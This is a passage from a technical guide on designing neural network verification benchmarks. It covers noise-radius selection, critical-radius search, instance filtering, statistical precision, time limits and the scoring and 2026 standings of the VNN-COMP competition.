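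The two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), shows this. With the box centred at x₀ = 0 and the rule y > 0.2, the worst case for ε up to 0.5 is at x = −ε, where y = 0.5 − ε, so the critical radius is 0.3. The interval method subtracts the highest value of ReLU(x), which is ε, from the lowest value of ReLU(x + 0.5), which is 0.5 − ε. Its lower bound on y is therefore 0.5 − 2ε, so it can prove the rule only below 0.15. Linear bounds are exact here, so they prove the rule at every radius below 0.3, including those between 0.15 and 0.3 where the interval method fails.

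On larger networks, linear bounds also fail at some radii below the critical radius, and there the verifier has to split. Better bounds start to fail at a larger radius, which narrows this range. Linear bounds normally treat a neuron as a function of a single number, its input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* treated it as a function of all the values summed to form z, and verified many more instances with a modest increase in computation. A benchmark whose radii are slightly too large for current verifiers can therefore become easy within a few years, although the critical radii stay the same.

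Difficulty can rise suddenly close to the critical radius. On the polynomial networks of Troxell and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved fewer instances as the box approached the decision boundary. The proofs it finished still took only about seven or eight seconds on average, while the failures ran for the full 300 seconds.

Above the critical radius, the problem gets easier again as the radius grows. Just above it, counterexamples may fill only a tiny part of the box, so an attack can miss them. At much larger radii, almost any attack succeeds.

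### Conventional values and sweeps

Most evaluators take the radius from earlier papers. Common values are 0.012, 0.02 and 0.1 on MNIST, and 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Using a conventional value makes new results comparable with old ones and avoids the suspicion that the evaluator picked a radius to suit a favoured tool. It is also the right choice for reporting how many images a network classifies robustly at a given noise level.

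But a conventional radius may fall outside the hard range. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tested the verifier Marabou with its standard bounds and with tighter ones on the first 100 MNIST test images at ε = 0.02. On a network labelled 5 × 100, the two versions solved 97 and 100 instances, so the benchmark barely separated them. On an 8 × 100 network, with the same images and radius, they solved 33 and 98.

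Changing the radius can also reverse which of two networks ranks as more robust. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested MNIST classifiers, each on training images it classified correctly. At a radius of 0.012, a network called relu_4_1024 was robust on 93% of its images and one called net on 100%. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 was robust on 66% and net on 49%.

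A sweep tests each image at several radii. It shows how running time and the share of sat answers change with ε, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the critical radius in advance. However, fewer images fit into the same computing time. Shmuel and Katz also verified the first MNIST test image at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, which they describe as "arbitrarily selected". This gave 36 queries per network, consistent with nine wrong classes at four radii, so all 36 results depend on one image. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP similarly uses three images per network and five radii for each.

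The results of a sweep are also not independent. An image that is robust at 0.06 is also robust at 0.04, so 15 instances from three images contain much less information than 15 instances from 15 images. This dependence can reveal verifier errors without extra runs, since a verifier that returns unsat at 0.06 and sat at 0.04 for the same image must have made a mistake.

### Searching for each image's critical radius

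An evaluator can also estimate each image's critical radius and set ε accordingly. The simplest method is binary search with a complete verifier. The evaluator tests the midpoint of the range, continues in the upper half if the answer is unsat and in the lower half if it is sat, and repeats.

Bosman and colleagues searched over noise radii for 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers with ReLU units and standard training. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those the network misclassified, which left 2,301 combinations of network and image. The search covered 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and each query could run for up to one hour on one processor core.

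Binary search over 200 values should need at most eight queries, but it took 12.7 on average because a timeout does not show which half to search next. Bosman and colleagues therefore also ran several queries at once. With two running, the search divides the remaining range into three parts. If the larger radius is unsat, the query at the smaller one is unnecessary and the search stops it. Likewise, a sat answer at the smaller radius makes the query at the larger one unnecessary.

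| Queries at once | Average queries per image | CPU time per image | Elapsed time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |

Bosman and colleagues prefer running two queries at once because this needs the fewest queries. The plain search may be better for building a benchmark, because it uses the least CPU time and a cluster can work on many images in parallel anyway. The 1,147 searches on training images would still take about 135 CPU-days.

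When every query between a proved radius and a refuted one timed out, Bosman and colleagues recorded the proved radius. This lowers the estimates, but it affected only 61 of the 2,301 cases. The fixed step of 0.002 is a bigger weakness for fragile images, because it is 40% of a critical radius of 0.005 but only 5% of one of 0.04. If each radius were about 3% larger than the one before, 200 values would cover the same range with uniform relative accuracy.

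Running an attack and bound propagation first takes little compute and shortens the search. The smallest radius at which the attack succeeds is an upper limit for the critical radius, and the largest radius at which bound propagation proves robustness is a lower limit. The complete verifier then only has to check radii between these limits.

### How critical radii are distributed

For 11 of the 12 classifiers, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. This is limited evidence because each test used at most 100 images, and a sample of that size also fits many similar distributions. An earlier study by J. Liu and colleagues, which used approximate radii, reported that the radii of some networks seem to follow a normal distribution instead. Bosman and colleagues also found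 that the radii of most of their adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution.

Even a rough fit is useful for planning. Suppose a network's critical radii are log-normal with a median of 0.04, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. These invented numbers imply that about 99% of images are robust at ε = 0.012 and 50% at ε = 0.04, close to the results for net. The critical radius lies between 0.8 and 1.25 times ε for about 34% of images at ε = 0.04, but for only about 2% at ε = 0.012. On such a network, the conventional value would produce a benchmark with very few instances near the critical radius.

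An evaluator can't reuse the radii on another network, because an image that is easy to attack on one network may be quite robust on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by critical radius for each network and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. On test images, the rank correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The critical radii of training and test images did not differ significantly on the same network, so for small MNIST networks it apparently matters little which set the images come from.

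The main limit of the search is the amount of computation it needs on larger networks. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to produce reliable distributions for CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images, even with α,β-CROWN on a GPU.

### A fraction of the exact radius

For their small exact-radius networks, Troxell and colleagues set ε between 0.5 and 0.9999 times the critical radius. Using the same fraction makes instances on different images and networks equally close to the critical radius, but fractions very close to 1 mostly test numerical tolerances.

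For larger networks, the limits from a binary search can replace the exact value. Any ε below the largest proved radius gives an unsat instance, provided the verifier's result is correct, and any ε at or above the smallest radius with a confirmed counterexample gives a sat one.

When ε depends on the critical radius, the share of unsat answers no longer measures how robust the network is, because the evaluator has fixed that share in advance. A paper that uses such instances should therefore report the radii, or their distribution, next to the verifiers' scores.

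### Pixel scale and normalised inputs

The same noise radius can appear as different numbers in different files, depending on the pixel scale. Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide by 255, so pixels lie between 0 and 1 and one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. On this scale, a radius of 8/255 is about 0.031, and the MNIST radius of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

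Many networks also expect normalised inputs, so the user subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. Only the division changes the noise radius. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a radius of 1/255 becomes 0.0039/0.2, or about 0.02. A reader who takes this 0.02 for a value on the 0-to-1 scale will think the noise is five grey levels instead of one. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, each channel needs its own radius.

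The traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Ladner and colleagues do not state the scale, but a radius of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would allow any image, so these are almost certainly grey levels. The safest solution is to build the normalisation into the network as its first layer, so that the property file can use ordinary pixel values.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they clip the box to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are black and can only become brighter, so clipping halves the width of their intervals. A counterexample outside the valid range is not an image, but it still counts if it lies within the bounds in the property file.

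### The radius for a random network

For a random network, the evaluator can estimate the critical radius on paper. The calculation is simplest for a network without biases and with two outputs, where the margin is the difference between the two scores. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the margin, so the margin at x₀ is exactly its gradient times the input:

margin = g₁x₁ + … + g_d x_d,

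where d is the number of inputs and g₁ to g_d are the partial derivatives. If the coordinates of x₀ have size about 1 and are unrelated to the gradient, this sum has a standard deviation of G, the Euclidean length of the gradient.

Noise of radius ε can lower the margin by about ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), the first-order estimate that Troxell and colleagues also use. For normally distributed derivatives, the sum in brackets is about G√(2d/π). A margin of size G therefore reaches zero at

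ε ≈ √(π/2)/√d ≈ 1.25/√d.

| Inputs | First-order critical radius | ε = 0.02 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 7% |
| 784 (MNIST size) | 0.045 | 45% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 size) | 0.023 | 88% |

The radius falls as d grows because the noise can push every coordinate in the direction that reduces the margin, while the terms of the margin itself have mixed signs and largely cancel.

These numbers need some corrections before use. Averaged over random networks, the margin is about 0.8 G, which gives an average radius of 1/√d. With ten outputs, the gap between the two highest scores is about half as large, and the average radius falls to about 0.48/√d, or 0.017 for 784 inputs. The radius also scales with the size of the input. Coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a typical size of 0.58, so all these values need multiplying by that factor. With random biases, the relation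 between margin and gradient no longer holds, so the evaluator has to compute both from the network.

The estimate also assumes that the gradient is constant throughout the box, which is more accurate when d is large. At the first-order critical radius, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.25, while the input has a length of 28 when d = 784 and 4.5 when d = 20. The noise changes the state of roughly 1.4% of first-layer neurons when d = 784 and 9% when d = 20. A single attack step against the gradient will usually show whether the estimate is close.

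Theorems about random ReLU networks support the scaling. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that, when the layers narrow quickly enough, most inputs have a counterexample at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x₀‖/√d, where ‖x₀‖ is the input's Euclidean length. Bubeck and co-authors extended this in 2021 to much wider two-layer networks and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find a counterexample. Bartlett and co-authors then covered networks of any fixed depth, under conditions on the widths, and explained the effect by showing that such networks are nearly linear around a typical input. With coordinates of size 1, ‖x₀‖ is √d, so the distance in the first theorem stays constant as d grows, which agrees with the length of 1.25 above. The theorems leave out the constants, so they can't supply a value of ε for a particular file.

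If an evaluator uses the same ε for several input sizes, a rise in running time could therefore come from the larger network or from noise that is larger relative to the critical radius. For example, an ε of 0.02 is far below the critical radius of a random network with 20 inputs but almost equal to that of one with 3,072 inputs. To measure the effect of size alone, the evaluator can scale ε by 1/√d or set it to a fixed fraction of each instance's first-order radius.

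Random networks also have a very wide hard range for weak methods. In the earlier example, with 100 inputs and five layers of 100 neurons, the first-order critical radius is about 0.125, but interval bounds stop proving a typical instance at about 0.0001, roughly a thousand times lower.

### Filtering by attack and by easy proof

An evaluator can fix ε instead of adjusting it for each image, then discard the easy instances. The α,β-CROWN team built VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark this way. They took CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 1/255 and removed those for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, along with those that a basic CROWN-like method could verify. From the rest, they drew 100 images at random for each of the two networks.

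The power-grid benchmark applies the same idea to the radius itself, with the noise size and permitted error adjusted according to whether a simple PGD search could easily find a counterexample.

Filtering saves a lot of computing time, and the easy instances it removes do little to distinguish good verifiers. But the results describe only the remaining instances. If a verifier proves 60% of a filtered benchmark, the network is not necessarily robust on 60% of its images. Readers need to know how many images each filter removed to calculate the share for the full set.

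Removing sat instances, which have counterexamples, also removes the chance to catch false proofs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, and Marabou's unsound proofs on it went unnoticed at first. The CIFAR100 benchmark, from the same team, uses small photographs in 100 classes and removes only instances that are easy to prove. The team kept counterexamples in about 18% of instances, or about 36 of 200, to catch unsound results. If an attack found these counterexamples, though, they are a weak test of soundness, because most verifiers' own attacks will find them too.

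Filtering instances with one competitor's method can distort the ranking. Suppose verifiers A and B each solve 60 of 100 instances. Both solve 40, only A solves 20, only B solves another 20, and neither solves the last 20. If the builder removes every instance that A solves, A scores 0 out of the remaining 40 and B scores 20. If the builder instead keeps only the instances that A solves, A scores 60 out of 60 and B scores 40.

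Real filters are milder than this. The α,β-CROWN team removed the instances that plain CROWN proves, and their own verifier is built on CROWN. This takes away some easy points from their tool, but it also removes instances that a different kind of verifier might fail to prove. The remaining instances need tighter bounds or splitting, which α,β-CROWN adds to CROWN. The filtered results alone don't show whether the filter helps or hurts the tool overall.

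When few of their CIFAR-10 instances finished, Bosman and colleagues decided against adding images selected because a verifier could finish on them, since this would have biased the distribution towards easy images.

A fairer filter would use a method that no competitor enters, such as plain interval bounds, or remove an instance only if several unrelated verifiers all solve it quickly. To keep a soundness check, the builder can include some images twice, once below the critical radius and once just above it. Both instances then share the same network and image, so these give no clue to the correct answer.

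## Choosing the number of instances, the time limits and the score

Computing time limits the size of most benchmarks. In VNN-COMP, the time limits of a benchmark's instances may add up to at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. A builder can divide this into 100 instances of 216 seconds or six instances of an hour. Many short runs give a more precise solved count, while a few long runs can show whether a verifier can solve the difficult instances at all.

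### What six hours buy

The 2026 benchmarks had 3,618 instances with time limits totaling 147.5 hours, so a verifier that timed out on all of them would run for about six days.

| Benchmark | Instances | Sum of limits | Average limit (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 6.0 hours | 20 s |
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 5.6 hours | 100 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 hours | 116 s |
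| CORA | 180 | 1.5 hours | 30 s |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 2.8 hours | 100 s |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 11.5 hours | 600 s |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 15.0 hours | 900 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 5.3 hours | 600 s |
| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 6.0 hours | 1,200 s |
| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 12 | 0.3 hours | 90 s |

Two regular benchmarks, LinearizeNN and ml4acopf, exceed the six-hour cap, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain the exceptions.

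Recent papers use several hundred instances. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 500, with 100 on each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduced 912 instances written as C programs. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran about 800 queries, but on only three networks and ten images.

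### What a solved count can resolve

Suppose a verifier solves 62 of 100 instances. For those 100 instances the count is exact. It becomes uncertain when the evaluator treats them as a sample from a larger set, such as all test images or all random networks of one size. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a solved share p out of n instances, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

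with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 of 32 | 45% to 77% |
| 62 of 100 | 52% to 71% |
| 124 of 200 | 55% to 68% |
| 620 of 1,000 | 59% to 65% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many instances.

Running two verifiers on the same instances makes the comparison more precise, because it can then leave out instances that both solve or both fail, which give no evidence about which is better. Suppose A solves 62 and B solves 56, with 10 solved only by A and 4 only by B. If the two were equally good, each of these 14 instances would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would then be 2 × 1,471/16,384, or about 0.18, so the six-instance lead is weak evidence that A is better.

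The same lead is stronger evidence if A solves everything that B solves plus six more, because the split is then 6 to 0 and the probability is 0.03. With 200 instances and the original proportions, the split is 20 to 8 and the probability is 0.04. A paper should therefore report how many instances each verifier solved that the other didn't, since the totals don't determine the result of the test.

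Ren and colleagues' best method solved 385 of the 500 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 371. The p-value for this difference depends on how many instances only one of them solved, which the published totals don't show. If their method solved every instance that α,β-CROWN solved, the p-value is 0.0001. If it solved 44 that α,β-CROWN didn't and missed 30 that α,β-CROWN did, the p-value is about 0.13.

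The number of instances also limits how precisely a benchmark can measure soundness. A verifier that makes no false claims on 50 independent sat instances could still have an error rate of up to 5.8% on similar instances, at 95% confidence.

### Instances that share a network or an image

These calculations assume that the instances are independent. Instances on the same network usually are not, because a network with loose bounds makes all of them harder. The within-network correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if sharing a network makes no difference and 1 if all instances on a network have the same result. With m images on each of K networks, the effective number of independent instances is

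Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For ρ = 0.3, this gives:

| Networks | Images per network | Instances | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

With five networks, using ten times as many images barely helps, and the effective number of instances cannot exceed 5/0.3, or about 17, however many images are used. Doubling the number of networks helps much more, even with half as many images on each.

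The best split depends on what a new network costs. If creating a network takes c_net seconds and running all verifiers on one instance takes c_inst seconds, the most precise result for a given total comes from

m = √( (c_net / c_inst) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

images per network. Random networks cost almost nothing, which again favours one input per network. With ρ = 0.3 and 216 seconds per instance, a classifier that trains in ten minutes should have two or three images, and one that trains in ten hours about 20. If ρ is only 0.05, the ten-minute classifier should have about seven. A small pilot run can supply a rough value of ρ.

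For a comparison between two verifiers, the relevant correlation is that of the difference between their results, because a network that is equally hard for both favours neither. A simple safeguard is to count each network once, as a win for whichever verifier did better on it. Even if one verifier wins on all of five networks, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so five networks are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Ren and colleagues' method solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on four networks and the same number on the fifth, which gives a p-value of 0.13 when the tie is left out.

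Shared images create a second kind of dependence, because some images are fragile on many networks. Both kinds occur in the study by Bosman and colleagues of warmstarting, which reuses information from one solved query to speed up the next. They tested each image at many noise radii, so at most 30 combinations of network and image produced about 800 queries. Pairing these queries gave 2,455 comparisons, all from the same ten images.

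The number of networks varies just as much in VNN-COMP. TinyImageNet has 200 instances on one network, and SAT ReLU has 100 instances on 100 networks. TinyImageNet therefore gives a more precise result for its one network, but SAT ReLU is better evidence about a class of networks.

### Time limits

VNN-COMP time limits often come from dividing the total time budget by the number of instances. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so a budget of 21,600 seconds gives each one a limit of 116 seconds. This is practical, but the limit can decide which tools succeed. α,β-CROWN solved each of the first ten ACAS Xu instances in 1.5 to 2.4 seconds, NeuralSAT in 11.1 to 11.5, and SobolBox in 65 to 70. NeuralSAT would have solved none of them with a 10-second limit, and SobolBox would have solved none with a 60-second limit.

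To choose a time limit, an evaluator can first run a few instances of each kind with a very long limit and plot how many each verifier solves over time. A sensible limit is one at which the curves have flattened. If one curve is still rising steeply, the ranking depends on the limit, and the evaluator should report results at several limits. Anyone can compute the results for a shorter limit from published running times, but a longer limit requires new runs.

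Most of the computing time goes to instances that the verifier fails to solve. If a verifier solves 62 of 100 instances in ten seconds each and times out on the other 38 after 216 seconds, the timeouts take up 93% of the total. Removing instances that no tool has come close to solving therefore frees time for many others, but the evaluator should report how many were removed.

### Machines and startup time

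A verifier built for GPUs and one built for many processor cores have no obvious common machine. VNN-COMP lets each team choose among three cloud machines that cost the same to rent:

- 8 virtual processors and a V100 GPU
- 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU
- 64 virtual processors and no GPU

In 2026, ten teams chose the A10G and three chose the machine without a GPU. The comparison therefore measures what a tool achieves for a given rental price. This price excludes the commercial licences that several tools need for software such as Gurobi and MATLAB.

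Testing every tool on a single machine can put some at a disadvantage. Ren and colleagues list an eight-core machine with 32 GB of memory and mention no GPU, although α,β-CROWN relies on one for much of its speed. A tool's settings also affect its results. In their tests, α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples and a rival, Oliva, found 44. An ordinary attack often finds counterexamples quickly, so α,β-CROWN may have run with a weak attack or none.

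Startup time is a smaller problem, but it matters more when limits are short. The organisers run each tool on tiny networks and take its fastest time as the overhead. In 2026 this ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT. ACT's overhead is 5% of a 216-second limit but more than half of the 20-second limit on safeNLP. The organisers therefore extend each tool's limits by its overhead. This doesn't correct for slow loading of large networks, because the overhead is measured on tiny ones.

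### Running times that end in a timeout

When a verifier times out at 216 seconds, we know only that its true running time is longer. Averaging running times therefore requires a rule for timeouts, and each of the usual rules can mislead. Suppose verifier A solves 62 of 100 instances in 20 seconds on average, verifier B solves 56 in 5 seconds on average, and both finish every instance they solve within 100 seconds.

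Averaging only over solved instances makes B look four times as fast, partly because B's average may leave out harder instances that A solved. If each timeout counts as the full limit, A looks better, with an average of 94 seconds to B's 98. With a limit of 100 seconds, A would average 50 seconds and B 47, reversing the ranking even though every answer and every solved time is the same. Some solver competitions count a timeout as twice the limit, which gives more weight to solved instances, but the average still depends on the limit.

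In their warmstarting study, Bosman and colleagues count each timeout as the full 3,600 seconds. For one group of 30 queries that had all timed out, they report that warmstarting reduced the average time from 3,600 seconds to 877, or by about 76%. The real reduction for those queries is at least that large. But warmstarting solved every query in the group, while the same network had 144 timeouts in total. The group therefore seems to leave out queries that timed out again, so 76% is not the typical reduction for a query that had timed out.

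A cactus plot shows running times without averaging them. For each verifier, the evaluator sorts the solved instances by running time and plots the time of the k-th fastest against k. For any time up to the limit, the reader can see how many instances each verifier solved within that time. A survival plot presents the same information by plotting the share of instances still unsolved against time.

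If instances have different time limits, a survival plot can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which removes an instance from the calculation once its limit has passed. The method assumes the limits are unrelated to difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark violates this assumption because its deliberately harder instances get three times as long.

Cactus plots also don't show which instances each verifier solved, so two verifiers with identical curves might have solved different ones. A scatter plot with one verifier's time on each axis and one point per instance shows these differences. When a plot pools several benchmarks, the largest one dominates it. SafeNLP, for example, makes up 32% of the instances in the 2026 regular track.

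### Points and penalties

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, whether sat or unsat, and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" get 0. Since 2025 the organisers have awarded no bonus for speed. They divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool reached and multiply by 100. A tool's final score is the sum of these scores over all benchmarks, and a benchmark with a negative total counts as 0.

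The penalty discourages guessing unless the guess is very likely to be right. An answer that is correct with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p exceeds 93.75%. SobolBox, which returns unsat answers without proving them, got credit for 204 of them in 2026 and received only two penalties. An unsat answer counts as correct unless some tool submits a valid counterexample, so even a false proof can go unpenalized.

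Equal weighting prevents safeNLP from deciding the competition, but it gives each instance on a small benchmark a large effect on the final score. One Cersyve instance is worth 8.3 points of the final score, while one safeNLP instance is worth 0.09. Errors also matter more on small benchmarks. On a benchmark of image-generating networks with 21 instances, SobolBox answered 19 correctly and 2 incorrectly, which gave 190 − 300 = −110 points and a score of 0. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN got 440 points for 59 correct answers and one incorrect one, behind Vibecheck, which took first place with 530 points for 53 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

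The floor at zero limits the damage from a faulty tool. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances but had 86 penalties, for a total of −3,270. The first 65 penalties cancelled all its points, and the other 21 had no effect. Still, if it had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89 points more and finished third instead of fourth.

Dividing by the best total also makes each verifier's score depend on the other verifiers' results. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored 61.5 points because ACT had the highest total, with 200 proofs whose soundness nobody has confirmed. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100.

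### When a counterexample counts

A sat answer needs a counterexample, and rounding makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some inputs violated the property being verified on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, an official one with no tolerance and another that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

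This tiny tolerance turned 433 unsat answers from correct to incorrect, because they now conflicted with an accepted counterexample. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox and 19 from NNV, which fell from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. A tolerance changes the question, since a property that holds exactly may fail under a slightly relaxed rule.

The 2026 rules keep the two purposes of a counterexample apart. The input must lie inside the box exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the output. For a rule that requires y > 0, where a counterexample needs y ≤ 0, the outcomes are as follows:

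- **y = −0.00003:** the sat answer earns 10 points, and every tool that answered unsat loses 150.
- **y = 0.00003:** the output misses by less than the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so the sat answer still earns 10 points. It can't be used against other tools, so an unsat answer can earn 10 points too.
- **y = 0.0002:** the counterexample is invalid and costs its tool 150 points.

In the middle case, two contradictory answers can both earn full points. This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but evaluators should not use such an instance to test soundness, because it has no settled answer. The check also runs on the processor type of each team's chosen machine, so a result very close to zero might still differ between teams.

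### The 2026 standings

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Sat | Unsat | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
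| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

In the extended track, which holds the six benchmarks that fewer than half the participants voted for, α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

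The last column mixes different faults. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, which is much less serious than a false proof.

The score also favors tools that enter many benchmarks. Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both, because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. It averaged 91 points on those, compared with 61 for NNV on 19. Someone who needs to verify a network of the kind Bright supports would learn more from the results on individual benchmarks than from the final ranking.

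α,β-CROWN leads Vibecheck by 65 points, 39 of which come from the traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. α,β-CROWN won nine of the 24 benchmarks, Vibecheck won two, and they tied on the other 13. If the benchmarks are independent, a 9 to 2 split has a p-value of 0.07. This makes α,β-CROWN the likely favourite on a new benchmark, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from thousands of instances.

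### What SuperSimple shows about worn-out benchmarks

Konstantin Kaulen entered the SuperSimple baseline partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. Without a GPU, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances (46%). More than half of the solved instances (823) were in safeNLP. It solved 32% of the instances in the other benchmarks.

It succeeded mostly on sat instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On safeNLP, its PGD attack found all 662 counterexamples that the leading tools found. A plain attack thus solves most of the competition's sat instances, and strong verifiers differ from simple ones mainly in how many proofs they find.

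On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. Differences of one or two instances don't help compare the leading tools, yet the benchmark counts as much in the ranking as much harder ones. It can still show whether a new tool works at all, since n2v solved only 60 instances. It would therefore work better as an entry test than as part of a ranking.

A benchmark may no longer be useful even if SuperSimple scores low on it. SuperSimple solved only 15 of the 60 LinearizeNN instances, but nine other tools solved all 60. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. No tool can solve more instances than α,β-CROWN did on those 13, although shorter time limits could still reveal gains in speed.

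### Vibecheck and tuning to public benchmarks

Vibecheck is a new verifier by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines known techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer solving, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". It finished well ahead of nnenum, an older verifier from the same group that runs only on CPUs and entered about half the benchmarks. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is encouraging but does not prove that it is sound.

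Vibecheck's result also raises the question of how much of a high score comes from fitting the tool to the benchmarks. Proposers published the benchmarks between April and June 2026, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July. In that time, a coding agent or any team with enough machines can test many changes against the public files, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone which teams did so.

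VNN-COMP has some protection against this. Benchmark proposers must supply a script that generates instances from a random seed, and Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams fixed their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The images may change with a new seed, but the networks often stay the same, and ACAS Xu has used the same ten properties for years. A team can therefore still choose the best splitting strategy for each network in advance.

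NNV's developers tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for everything else. The main version may not match the competition results without similar tuning.

Participants also influence which benchmarks count, because they vote on what enters the regular track and can favour benchmarks that their tools support. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks does not explain why its tool came first. The tool got full marks on the other 17 and scored slightly less than Vibecheck on the team's own seven.

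The 2025 and 2026 organisers both list less tuning as a goal for future competitions. An evaluator with a smaller benchmark can reduce tuning more easily by publishing a few networks for development and withholding others, trained or generated in the same way, until every team has submitted its code. Running each tool with its default settings and again with its developers' settings would show how much of its score comes from tuning.

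## Judging how far the results carry, to trained networks and to deployed systems

Withholding networks until teams have submitted their code helps to show how much of a score comes from tuning, but not whether the results carry over to trained classifiers or to systems in use. A ranking of verifiers on random networks may not hold for trained ones, because training changes what makes a network hard to verify. Even a correct proof about a trained network can leave out whatever goes wrong in operation.

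### A matched comparison

To test whether rankings carry over from random to trained networks, an evaluator should vary only the training. Suppose the architecture has 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. The evaluator draws 20 untrained networks with He-initialized weights and trains 20 copies with each of the three usual methods (standard, adversarial and certified). The first network in every group gets the same five MNIST test images, the second network in every group gets another five, and so on. The trained networks should classify their images correctly. For an untrained network, the property to verify concerns whatever class it predicts.

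It is better to set the noise radius ε to the same fractions of each instance's critical radius, for example 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, than to use one ε for all 80 networks. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1, an untrained ten-class network has an average critical radius of about 0.01, whereas an MNIST classifier trained for robustness can withstand 0.1 on most images. At ε = 0.1, almost every untrained instance would have a counterexample, so the untrained group would mostly test how well verifiers find counterexamples, while the robustly trained groups would mostly test how well they prove robustness.

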